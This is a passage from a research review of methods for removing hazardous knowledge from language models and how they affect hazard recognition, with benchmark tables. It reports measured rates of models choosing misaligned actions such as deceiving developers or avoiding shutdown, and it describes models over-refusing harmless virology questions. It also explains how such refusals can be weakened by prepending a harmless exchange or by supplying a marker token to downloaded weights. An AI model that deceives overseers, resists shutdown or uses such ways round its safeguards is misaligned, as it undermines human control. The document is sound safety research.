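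Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained on unfiltered data. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released one on 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still very good at hacking. The older K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

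The modest effect fits Bengio and colleagues' observation that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. A developer could remove more hacking skill by discarding more text about software flaws, but programming agents need some of that text. Neither AsiaOne nor Maier reports how the two versions compared at noticing flaws in their own code.

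## Whether a model can flag dangers in a field it has not learned

A model that has never learned virology can't explain why a step in a virology lab is dangerous, but it might still recognise that it doesn't understand the step well enough. People often do this. Someone who knows no chemistry may leave an unlabelled bottle alone because they don't know what is in it. If agents could do the same, developers could remove hazardous knowledge without causing many more accidents, and premise 3, that noticing hazards draws on the removed knowledge, would be mostly wrong.

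### Learning from toxic text

Early evidence, from work on toxic language such as insults, threats and obscenities, gives little support to the hope that a model can flag dangers it has not learned about. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of the same data. They used a toxicity classifier, set at several thresholds, to choose which documents to discard. They then fine-tuned every model on labelled examples and tested how well it told toxic passages from harmless ones. The models trained with the strictest filters wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxic passages. Models trained on data from which the least toxic documents had been removed were the best at identifying them.

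A strict filter also leaves less text to learn from, which could have caused the decline by itself, but a separate comparison makes this less likely. Removing academic papers, about 13% of the data, did not change the ability to identify toxicity. Removing books, which were only 7% of the data but unusually toxic, lowered the average score over four tests from 88.6 to 87.5. The loss was small, but it remained after further training on labelled examples.

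For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built WMDP, trained models with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. The models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as the share of 4chan posts rose.

The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. If a probe can easily separate toxic from harmless text, the model represents the difference clearly. On average, probes were about one percentage point more accurate on the model trained with the most 4chan data than on the one trained with none, and a few parts of the first model separated toxic from harmless text noticeably better.

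Their explanation starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction, and some directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that rarely appeared in training was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as its share of the data grew. On this account, a filter could do more than remove facts. It could also blur what the model still knows about the subject with unrelated things.

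It is easier to steer a model away from a concept it represents clearly. Without any intervention, the model trained with 10% 4chan data wrote more toxic text than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 compared with 41.4. Li, Chen and colleagues then weakly shifted both models' activations away from the toxic direction during generation. The 4chan-trained model's score fell to 16.3, well below the clean model's 36.3. With more than 10% 4chan data, the benefit shrank.

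*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a similar pattern for harmful requests. Attacks succeeded more often against a model trained only on the safest text than against one trained on everything, probably because, the researchers suggest, the first model had not seen enough unsafe material. Attacks became less successful when they added unsafe material rewritten in a careful, explanatory way to the training data.

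Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that training a model without most discussion of AI made it less likely to choose misaligned actions. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied what the training data said about AI systems. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding a shutdown. Choosing at random would give a misaligned answer 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary data picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained without most discussion of AI picked it 31% of the time.

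Adding text helped far more than removing it. When Tice and colleagues kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the total, the figure fell to 9%. They had written these documents to match the test questions, but the figure also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching documents. The documents often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it. The model trained on filtered data had seen almost no examples of this, and Tice and colleagues think it probably did not know why it should avoid such actions.

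A model trained with both the filter and the added documents did about as well as one trained with the documents alone. Removing the bad examples therefore seems to have done little harm once the model was trained on good ones. In chemistry, a good example might be a laboratory accident report that explains what the chemist should have done. A developer who filters out weapons research could add more reports like that, although the analogy is loose because these questions tested a model's inclinations and required no chemistry.

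### Why technical knowledge may be different

A model can usually judge an insult from the words alone. Almost all of those words also appear in harmless text, so a model trained with a toxicity filter still learns them and mainly loses practice in judging how people combine them. A virology filter removes many of the field's terms themselves. Text about virology then looks unfamiliar to the model, which could help, because the model might learn to notice unfamiliar text.

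But the wording of a technical instruction may not show that it is dangerous. The instruction to evaporate the old ether sounds like any other step in a procedure, and practice in judging tone would not help a model notice the danger. The toxicity studies could therefore overstate the damage filtering does when danger comes with unfamiliar words, and understate it when the words are familiar.

### Removing medicine one token at a time

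Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied technical knowledge more directly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to keep biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, virology and neurology, but not public health or non-medical genetics.

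They filtered individual tokens because medical text was scattered through the training data. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. A classifier for whole documents flagged 18% of all documents, but about half of the tokens in those weren't medical. Discarding the flagged documents would have removed that harmless text and still left many medical passages in the others.

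Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They selected 600 features related to medicine and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. A token next to a medical one needed to activate only one, so that the label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter". They labelled a sample of text this way and used it to train a small classifier, which then labelled the full training data.

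They tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for the words that follow, but it isn't trained to predict that token. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see it.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the model produced by removal while using about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It could match the model produced by document filtering with about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores dropped slightly in biology but held steady in other subjects.

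The written answers show how this loss could affect protective knowledge. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with removal wrote about cell division. The model trained with whole documents removed came closer, but attributed the illness to *Salmonella* and other wrong causes. The three filtered models had lost an ordinary food-safety warning, and their answers gave no indication that this knowledge was missing.

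### Recognising the field

The filtered models still distinguished medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained probes to separate medical from non-medical tokens, and these worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one. The gap was smaller for larger models.

They then tested whether a model could use this difference. They fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse common health questions and answer general requests as usual, then tried them on new examples of both. The model trained with removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse notably more general requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one.

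The model trained with whole documents removed learned the task badly and refused general requests nearly as often as medical ones. This may have depended on the form of the refusal. In another version of the experiment, the models refused by producing a single special token instead of a sentence. In that version, the same model rarely refused general requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical questions.

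Rathi and Radford argue that their removal result does not contradict the toxicity studies, even though the model got better at refusing a subject after losing it. On their account, refusal training taught the model to separate text like its training data from text unlike it, which is much easier than judging whether familiar words are toxic. It fits this account that removal, which hid medical tokens from the model entirely, led to more refusals than masking, which let the model read them.

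If the model was relying on unfamiliarity, it should have had trouble distinguishing between texts that were all unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes could still tell medical text from other text, but those on token-filtered models were substantially worse at telling the two specialities apart than those on the unfiltered model or the model trained with whole documents removed.

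This result is the study's most relevant to hazard recognition, but also one of its weakest. The two specialities are different subjects, whereas a safe step and a dangerous one may belong to the same subject. The study ran the probes only on models with 61 million parameters, which are tiny even for research. The gap in recognising medicine as a whole narrowed as models got larger, and this one might too, but a larger model would still have no medical text to learn the difference from.

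### When unfamiliarity helps

Some agents can flag a dangerous request just by recognising its field. Suppose an office assistant that orders supplies has never learned virology and receives a request for a virus sample. It can pass the request to a person because it is unlike the assistant's usual work, without identifying which viruses are dangerous. Such requests are rare, so referring them causes little disruption.

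An agent that has not learned virology would meet unfamiliar text all day in a virology laboratory. Suppose it plans 200 steps in a week, all of which mention viruses, and four of them are dangerous. If it stops at everything unfamiliar, it stops 200 times, and 196 of those are false alarms. The laboratory would soon train or instruct it to carry on, and it would then carry on with the dangerous steps too. The laboratory needs an agent that can pick out the four dangerous steps, and it can't do that by unfamiliarity because all 200 are unfamiliar.

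The ether bottle causes the opposite problem. A filter aimed at explosives might remove most of what a model could learn about peroxides but leave thousands of ordinary references to ether, evaporation and old bottles. The instruction would then contain only familiar words, and nothing in it would indicate that the model lacked relevant knowledge, because the instruction doesn't mention peroxides.

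Unfamiliarity therefore works best as a warning sign when the removed text covers the dangerous topics and little else. Such a match is plausible for misuse, since a request for weapons instructions is likely to use the vocabulary of the removed documents. A match is less likely for accidents, which often happen during routine work with common materials and depend on circumstances, such as a bottle's age, that have no technical vocabulary of their own.

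### Marking hazardous text instead of removing it

Lee and colleagues' method, Token Inoculation, leaves hazardous knowledge in the model instead of removing it, and uses a special token to control when the model expresses it. The provider can insert this token into the model's input, but doesn't in normal use.

The method has two stages and starts with a model that has already been through ordinary training. In the first stage, the model trains on 5,000 documents from WMDP's biology forget set and 10,000 from Wikipedia. In the forget-set documents, the marker appears before every sentence that scores above a threshold for hazard. Training doesn't reward the model for predicting the marker, so the model learns only what kind of text tends to follow it.

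The hazard score comes from two lists of keywords. One covers laboratory manipulation, with terms such as "plasmid" and "gene editing", and the other covers clinical medicine, with terms such as "patient" and "outbreak". Another model turns each sentence into a vector, and the researchers average the vectors of 1,000 sentences from each group. If m is the manipulation average, k the clinical average and s the vector of a new sentence, then

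hazard score = the cosine of the angle between s and m − k.

A score near 1 means the sentence points strongly towards manipulation. With the threshold at 0.15, about 40% of the sentences receive the marker. This is a crude measure of danger. In one published example, one marked sentence lists the immune cells that keep the Epstein–Barr virus under control, which would be of little use to an attacker. The model still learns from that sentence, whereas a filter that made the same mistake would have deleted it.

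The second stage fine-tunes the model to answer hazardous questions after the marker and to refuse them without it. The training data contains 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker just before the answer, 500 of the same questions with no marker and a refusal as the answer, and 7,089 ordinary examples so that the model still answers everything else.

Lee and colleagues compared the method with RMU and with plain refusal training, which used the same ordinary examples and refusals but no marked answers. The table shows their results, in percentages, for Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The MMLU figure is an average over biology, virology and non-science subjects.

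| Result | Original | Token Inoculation | Plain refusal training | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, correct choices | 79.2 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 22.9 |
| MMLU, correct choices | 79.7 | 74.2 | 47.9 | 72.7 |
| WMDP biology, written answers refused | 0.5 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 0.4 |
| WMDP biology, written answers with usable hazardous detail | 45.0 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 13.8 |
| MMLU virology, written answers refused | 0.0 | 30.1 | 48.2 | 0.0 |
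| MMLU virology, written answers correct | 34.3 | 29.5 | 21.7 | 24.7 |

Some WMDP scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Plain refusal training blocked the most hazardous answers, but the model also refused questions on harmless subjects, and its MMLU average fell by nearly half. The model trained with RMU kept most of that average, but when it had to write answers to hazardous questions, it almost never refused, and 91% of its answers were wrong.

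Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one number, the harmonic mean of two fractions, which is low if either fraction is low. The first is the fraction of the original WMDP score that was removed, and the second is the fraction of the original virology score that remains. For Token Inoculation these are 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77 and 48.2/53.6 = 0.90, which combine to about 0.83. RMU scored 0.69 and plain refusal training scored 0.42, though the refusal training score varied greatly between training runs.

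Token Inoculation also had the highest combined score on the four other models they tried. On Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters, it scored 0.79 against 0.76 for plain refusal training, a difference well within the variation between runs. It also did better than the alternatives in cybersecurity over the range tested. However, harmless and hazardous security knowledge are so close that the researchers had to add nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data to keep the model from refusing too much.

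Both stages seem to matter. Without the markers in the first stage, Qwen2.5-14B still answered 36.9% of the WMDP questions correctly, about twice as many as with the full method. The knowledge survives, since the model's WMDP score returned to 80.4% when the researchers supplied the marker. A user who typed the marker into a question gained nothing, and the model refused slightly more often than before. The method protects a model only while the provider controls it, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model could insert the marker in the right place.

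### Knowing more and refusing more precisely

These comparisons leave open whether the hazardous knowledge itself made the refusals more precise. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying the share of the 2,000 marked questions that came with a correct answer, from 30% to 100% in five steps. Everything else stayed the same, and they trained five models at each step. They then measured each model's refusal selectivity:

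selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused ÷ share of WMDP questions refused)

A model that refuses hazardous and harmless questions at the same rate scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. For the written answers in the table, the score works out to about 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

Models that kept more hazardous knowledge, as measured by their WMDP score with the marker present, tended to be more selective. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the models rank on the two measures, was 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It covers 24 models and leaves out one, under a rule Lee and colleagues had set to exclude any model that refused too few hazardous questions or too many harmless ones. The correlation accounts for a little under a third of the variation in the rankings, so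 much else affected selectivity.

The researchers assigned the share of correct answers, but the knowledge each model kept was a result of training, so something else could have influenced both knowledge and selectivity. A smaller test with longer written answers partly addresses this problem. Across its 15 models, selectivity correlated at 0.68 with the knowledge they kept and at 0.52 with the share of correct answers. The 0.52 correlation is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers assigned that share themselves.

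Misinformation is also different from ignorance. For the models at the bottom of the range, 70% of the marked questions in training had come with wrong answers. These models may have done worse at refusing because their training was inconsistent, not because they lacked knowledge. A model that had never read about the subject might behave differently, but the experiment didn't include one.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the model bases its refusals on the answer it would otherwise give. They examined its activations just before it responded and found that those for hazardous and harmless questions overlapped heavily. About 43% of the harmless virology questions fell within the region that held 90% of the hazardous WMDP questions. After plain refusal training, the boundary between refusing and answering ran through the overlap, so a virology question in that region was as likely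 to be refused as a hazardous one. After Token Inoculation, the model refused nearly all of the hazardous questions nearest the far end but only about a third of the virology questions beside them. It had evidently learned to use some difference between the two that plain refusal training had not taught it.

### Two findings about different boundaries

Rathi and Radford found that a model refused questions about a subject more readily after losing its knowledge of that subject, and Lee and colleagues found that a model refused more selectively when it had kept more knowledge. These findings can both be true because the models had different tasks. Rathi and Radford's model had to separate health questions from general requests, with any medical questions removed from the general set, while Lee and colleagues' model had to separate hazardous biology from introductory virology. A model can do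 the first task by detecting that a subject is unfamiliar, but this helps with the second only if hazardous questions are unfamiliar and harmless ones are not.

Token-filtered models had trouble with neurology and infectious disease, which suggests, as Lee and colleagues' result does, that separating one part of a field from another takes some knowledge of the field. Together the two findings give premise 3 moderate support, more than either does alone, because one study removed knowledge and the other preserved it. Neither comes close to measuring how much removing knowledge weakens a model's ability to flag danger. Rathi and Radford's evidence on this point comes from probes on very small models, and Lee and colleagues didn't test a model trained on filtered data.

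A very precise filter might weaken this support. If it removed only hazardous virology, only hazardous questions would be unfamiliar to the model, and it could refuse them selectively without knowing what it was refusing. The filters that developers have described are much less precise. Even a perfect filter would not help a model flag a routine procedure that is dangerous only because it contains a mistake.

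### Refusing a question and noticing an accident

Both studies asked models questions whose subject was clear and gave them no tasks to carry out. An agent at work, by contrast, has only an instruction from someone who usually means well and expects the work to continue. In Alt's simulator, even models that had lost no knowledge often took actions they had refused in a chat.

A model can also refuse a hazardous question without recognizing the danger, if it refuses every question about virology. Such a model would also refuse to tell a worried technician how a virus spreads in a poorly ventilated room. Its refusals would look safe in a test of misuse, much like the harmless answers that Jiang and colleagues traced to ignorance. Token Inoculation doesn't completely avoid this problem, since the model still refused 30% of ordinary virology questions. If a laboratory asked the provider to supply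 the marker, the model would stop refusing those questions, but it would also stop refusing hazardous ones. The agent's safety would then depend on whether it used its knowledge to spot dangers, which these tests of refusal didn't measure.

The probe results need similar care, because a model may hold information that it doesn't use. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes fine-tuning three code-writing models until they complied with most harmful requests. The researchers then trained probes on 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. Given one request of each kind, a probe on the models' later layers still ranked the harmful one higher more than 97% of the time. The models therefore complied with most harmful requests even though they contained the information needed to tell them from harmless ones. Likewise, a filtered model whose activations separate medical from ordinary text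 may not act on that difference unless someone trains it to.

The ability to produce harmful material may be separate from the ability to recognise it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested this by removing the weights that a model used to write harmful answers, then measuring separately whether it could still refuse harmful requests, explain what made them harmful, and detect them. The results support the distinction. The ability to write harmful answers was separable from the ability to refuse them, and much of the underlying knowledge survived. But the altered model also began to refuse when asked only to explain or detect harm. An agent with this fault might recognise a hazard and still fail to warn about it.

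## Separating harmful from protective knowledge inside the model

According to premise 4, hazardous knowledge can't be removed without also removing the part a model needs to notice danger. RMU and data filtering are poor tests of this premise because both act on whole subjects. Newer methods are more selective. Some edit only the directions in a model's activations that the model doesn't use for harmless questions. Others collect the hazardous knowledge in one part of the network, which the developer can then delete.

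### Protecting the directions that harmless questions use

One can picture a token's activations as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, published in October 2026, Niccolò Ronchetti describes a way to edit a model without disturbing the arrows that harmless questions produce. A table of weights W turns incoming activations h into W·h, and an edit ΔW changes that output by ΔW·h. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) restricts the edit in five steps:

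1. Run harmless queries through the model and record the activations h that enter the table, token by token.
2. Average the products h·hᵀ over all tokens. The result, K, records how strongly the queries use each direction.
3. Find the smallest set of main directions that accounts for 95% of the total in K, and make them the columns of a matrix V.
4. Compute the projector P = I − V·Vᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every arrow unchanged.
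5. Apply the edit ΔW·P instead of ΔW.

The projector deletes the part of an arrow that lies along the protected directions. An arrow made up entirely of those directions becomes zero before ΔW acts on it, so the edit has no effect on it. The edit can still affect the remaining 5% of the harmless activity.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and harmless questions use the direction (1, 0). The projector then turns any arrow (x, y) into (0, y). A hazardous arrow (0.8, 0.6) has length 1 and becomes (0, 0.6), so the edit can act on 0.6² = 36% of its squared length. A hazardous arrow (0.98, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2), which leaves only about 4%. When the hazardous and harmless arrows nearly coincide, a developer can barely change the hazardous one without giving up protection for the harmless one. Premise 4 is the claim that warnings and methods of attack usually lie this close together.

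Ronchetti found that 95% of the harmless activity took up only 8% of the dimensions in the layers chosen for editing. That leaves 92% of the dimensions free, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the hazardous activity lies in them. In the two-dimensional example, half of the dimensions are free whether the edit can reach 36% of the hazardous arrow or 4%. The 8% figure also came from only 100 harmless queries. Elsewhere in the network, going from 10 queries to 500 raised the protected share from 4.0% to 26.6%, so a developer who wanted to protect many kinds of safety knowledge would have less room to edit.

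Ronchetti tried two kinds of edit on four open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. One trains a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, to get worse at predicting 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity forget set. The other involves no training and subtracts the main hazardous directions from the weights:

W′ = W − W·P_f·P

Here P_f keeps only the directions that the hazardous passages use most. The harmless queries came from ConceptGuard, a set of paired examples that Kale and Harris built. Ronchetti held back 519 pairs to measure how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table gives percentages before and after editing.

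| Model and edit | Harmful requests complied with | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, adapter | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, adapter | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, direct edit | 30.6 → 40.9 | 41.1 → 39.1 | 57.1 → 54.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, adapter | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, direct edit | 78.0 → 73.2 | 38.4 → 31.5 | 52.4 → 41.1 |
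| SmolLM3-3B, adapter | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

The adapter worked best on Qwen, which then complied with far fewer harmful requests. But Qwen's WMDP score barely changed, so it had mostly kept the knowledge and refused more often. Ronchetti draws the same conclusion, which also explains why SmolLM3, a model that almost never refused to begin with, didn't improve. Qwen's refusals were also fairly easy to weaken. In a separate test, placing one harmless question and answer before the harmful request raised compliance from 1.5% to 15.8%. This matters for agents because their context is usually full of harmless material.

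Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it lost much of its general knowledge too. According to Ronchetti, MMLU fell whenever the WMDP score fell substantially. In Gemma, increasing the share of harmless activity protected during direct editing from 90% to 99% reduced the WMDP drop from 6.1 points to 1.0 and the MMLU drop from 7.5 points to 0.6. These results support premise 4, though only for cybersecurity, small models and edits to one type of weight in the last quarter of the layers.

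OBU's own measure of harmless ability did not detect the damage to Granite, because it counts how many harmless queries a model complies with, whether or not the answers are right. The adapter training lowered Granite's MMLU score by 20 points, but its score on OBU's measure went from 99.6% to 99.8%. A model that gave confident but wrong advice about a chemical spill would score as well as one that gave correct advice.

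The harmless queries are fairly promising for preserving protective knowledge. GPT-5 identified the concept behind each harmful prompt and wrote a harmless counterpart, and two graduate students checked its work. Kale and Harris note that the harmless examples lean towards defensive and educational uses, so a safety manual would probably be protected. But the dataset excludes explicit bioterrorism and mostly covers lesser harms, such as fraud and disinformation, so queries like these would protect little of what a chemistry or virology agent needs to know. Only about 12% of the pairs concern cybersecurity, the subject of all the hazardous passages.

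Laboratory subjects may also be among the harder ones to separate. Kale and Harris tested four other unlearning methods on two models and, for each method on each model, ranked the concepts by how well their harmful uses were separated from harmless ones. Chemical synthesis was among the bottom three in three of the eight rankings, and robotics was in six.

### Confining hazardous knowledge during pretraining

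OBU has to separate knowledge that a model has already mixed together. A developer who trains a model from scratch can try to prevent the mixing. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024). For each piece of training text, the learning algorithm computes a gradient, which indicates how to adjust every weight to reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. The mask usually contains only ones and zeros, so training on a virology paper could change only the weights in one region of the network, which the developer could later delete.

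Igor Shilov and colleagues refined the idea in *Beyond Data Filtering*, calling their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). To remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia, they reserved a small share of the weights in every layer and followed three rules:

- Text labelled as biology can change only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network has to manage without them.
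- Text with no label trains the whole network as usual.

After training, SGTM sets the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of skill in other subjects, the SGTM model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. It also retained more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science than the model trained with the broad filter, which had removed those subjects too. The SGTM model needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5%. The model had only 254 million parameters, so it was far too weak to test as an agent.

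SGTM works well even when labels are incomplete. Once the labelled texts have made the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change the same weights. Researchers call this absorption. When Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning Spanish, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

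The same effect could remove protective knowledge. A biosafety manual shares many terms with virology papers, so if nobody labels it, the reserved weights might absorb much of its content, which the developer would then delete along with the hazardous knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the text outside biology had no label. This risk is inferred from how the method works, as the experiments didn't trace which weights learned from safety texts. Developers could reduce it by labelling safety manuals as harmless, which would make the rest of the network learn from them.

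Shilov and colleagues took their biology labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. An article on laboratory biosafety might score almost equally as biology and as medicine, so a small difference in scores could decide whether the model kept what it learned from the article.

### Four modules and sixteen configurations

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend gradient routing to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small networks, or modules, to each layer. The output of the enlarged layer is

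h_out = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

E₁ is the core, which is always on, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The four modules cover virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialised code. One training run therefore gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, so a developer could serve different versions to different users.

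When a virology paper comes up in training, the core and the virology module both help predict its text, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's summary of the research it took part in, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the core as frozen during this step, but in the main experiments the core also learned from about half of the specialised batches.

Roland and colleagues can adjust how often the core learns from specialised text, and their tests show a trade-off much like the one in premise 4. They measured each model's skill by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same skill. In small models trained on children's stories, changing the setting from never to always raised the ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but it also raised the ratio for the subjects they were trying to remove from 0.69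 to 0.89. A developer could use this setting to keep more of the knowledge that hazardous and harmless subjects share, but would also keep more hazardous knowledge.

Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters on realistic data. GRAM came close to data filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects grew with scale. GRAM did better than filtering when only half of the training text had labels, probably because of absorption. In that case, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

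These tests measured how well the models predicted text, which may not reflect how well they would perform a task. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive the post-training that turns a model into an assistant or agent. They warn that capabilities that overlap heavily might be impossible for any method to separate. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

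Some sample stories give a rough idea of how a missing module can change how a model interprets a situation. In one prompt, Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. A small GRAM model continued the story with a glowing alien in the yard when its module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. In another prompt, a boy has ten minutes left to light some fireworks. With the module for deadlines off, the continuation dropped the time limit, although the boy still wondered whether a firework might explode.

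The continuations were coherent, and nothing in them suggested that the model had lost any knowledge. They are single samples from a toy model, so they are not evidence about laboratory accidents. But an agent without its virology module might similarly mistake a dangerous step for an ordinary one.

Roland and colleagues labelled their realistic data by source. They assigned all the virology papers they took from a biomedical database to the virology module, and papers that a preprint archive had filed under security, networking or operating systems to the cybersecurity module. All the general web text went to the core. A virology paper about preventing laboratory infections would therefore go to the removable module, while the same advice on a university's website could go to the core. The cybersecurity module would receive papers on repairing flaws as well as papers on exploiting them.

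Removing a module would probably leave common warnings intact, because the core could learn them from ordinary web pages. Warnings that appear only in specialist papers would be more likely to disappear.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

SGTM and GRAM require a developer to train the model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start with a model that has already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, was published in October 2026 and works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few of them to process each token, for example 8 out of 256. REX then proceeds in three stages:

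1. Count how often hazardous and general texts use each expert. In every layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous texts favour most, and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training, with hazardous text able to change only the copies and general text able to change only the original experts. General text can't use the copies during this stage, and the router learns to send hazardous tokens to them.
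3. Delete the copies, then apply a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models and retrained them on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with no life-science material. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in biology.

| Result | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
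| After REX | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Retrained with the copies attached, then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| Retrained without the copies | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| MMLU biology and health, before and after REX | 86.9 → 66.9 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 81.5 → 59.8 |
| Other MMLU subjects, before and after REX | 81.7 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 83.2 | 73.1 → 70.3 |

After the same retraining, a version of Qwen3.5 treated with RMU went from 44.1% to 78.3%, so REX's removal lasted much better. But REX's best figures depend on putting the copied experts back before retraining. New knowledge related to biology then collects mainly in the copies, and the developer deletes them again before release, so someone who downloads the model doesn't have them. When Jin and colleagues retrained the REX version of Qwen3.5 without the copies, its score rose to 63.0%, which undid about 60% of the original drop. An attacker who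 retrained it on biology papers could presumably recover more.

REX also relies heavily on RMU. Deleting the copied experts lowered Qwen3.5's score only to 62.9%, and the RMU stage then lowered it to 32.4%. An agent built on a REX model might therefore produce gibberish, as RMU models often do, when it reads a manual on handling viruses. The tests included no open-ended questions on hazardous subjects, so they wouldn't have revealed this.

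Jin and colleagues report that deleting the copied experts from Qwen3.5 changes its MMLU score by less than 3 points, but their baseline is the model after most of the REX process is complete. Compared with the original model, the score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% of the loss. When REX targeted cybersecurity instead, accuracy in four computer science subjects fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

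On Intern-S2, using only REX's RMU stage did far less damage to neighbouring subjects than using all of REX. The biology and health score was 85.8% with RMU alone and 68.2% with REX, although the WMDP scores were similar, at 33.3% and 29.6%. After retraining, however, the WMDP score of the RMU-only version returned to 81.0%, so most of the hazardous knowledge had evidently remained in the model. REX's removal lasted better, but it lowered scores in the neighbouring subjects by about 20 points.

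This is the strongest evidence for premise 4 from any of these methods, because the models are large and recent. A loss of 20 points across biology and health very likely includes some protective knowledge, although we can't tell from exam scores which warnings were lost. Qwen3.5 recovered part of the loss during retraining, when its score in these subjects rose to 72.8%.

The labels may have caused some of that damage. REX treated the WMDP forget sets as hazardous and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as general. The biology forget set is made up of research papers, and REX did not exempt the ordinary biology in them. As with GRAM, a journal article on biosafety could be labeled hazardous while a web page with the same advice was labeled general.

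### What better separation can't fix

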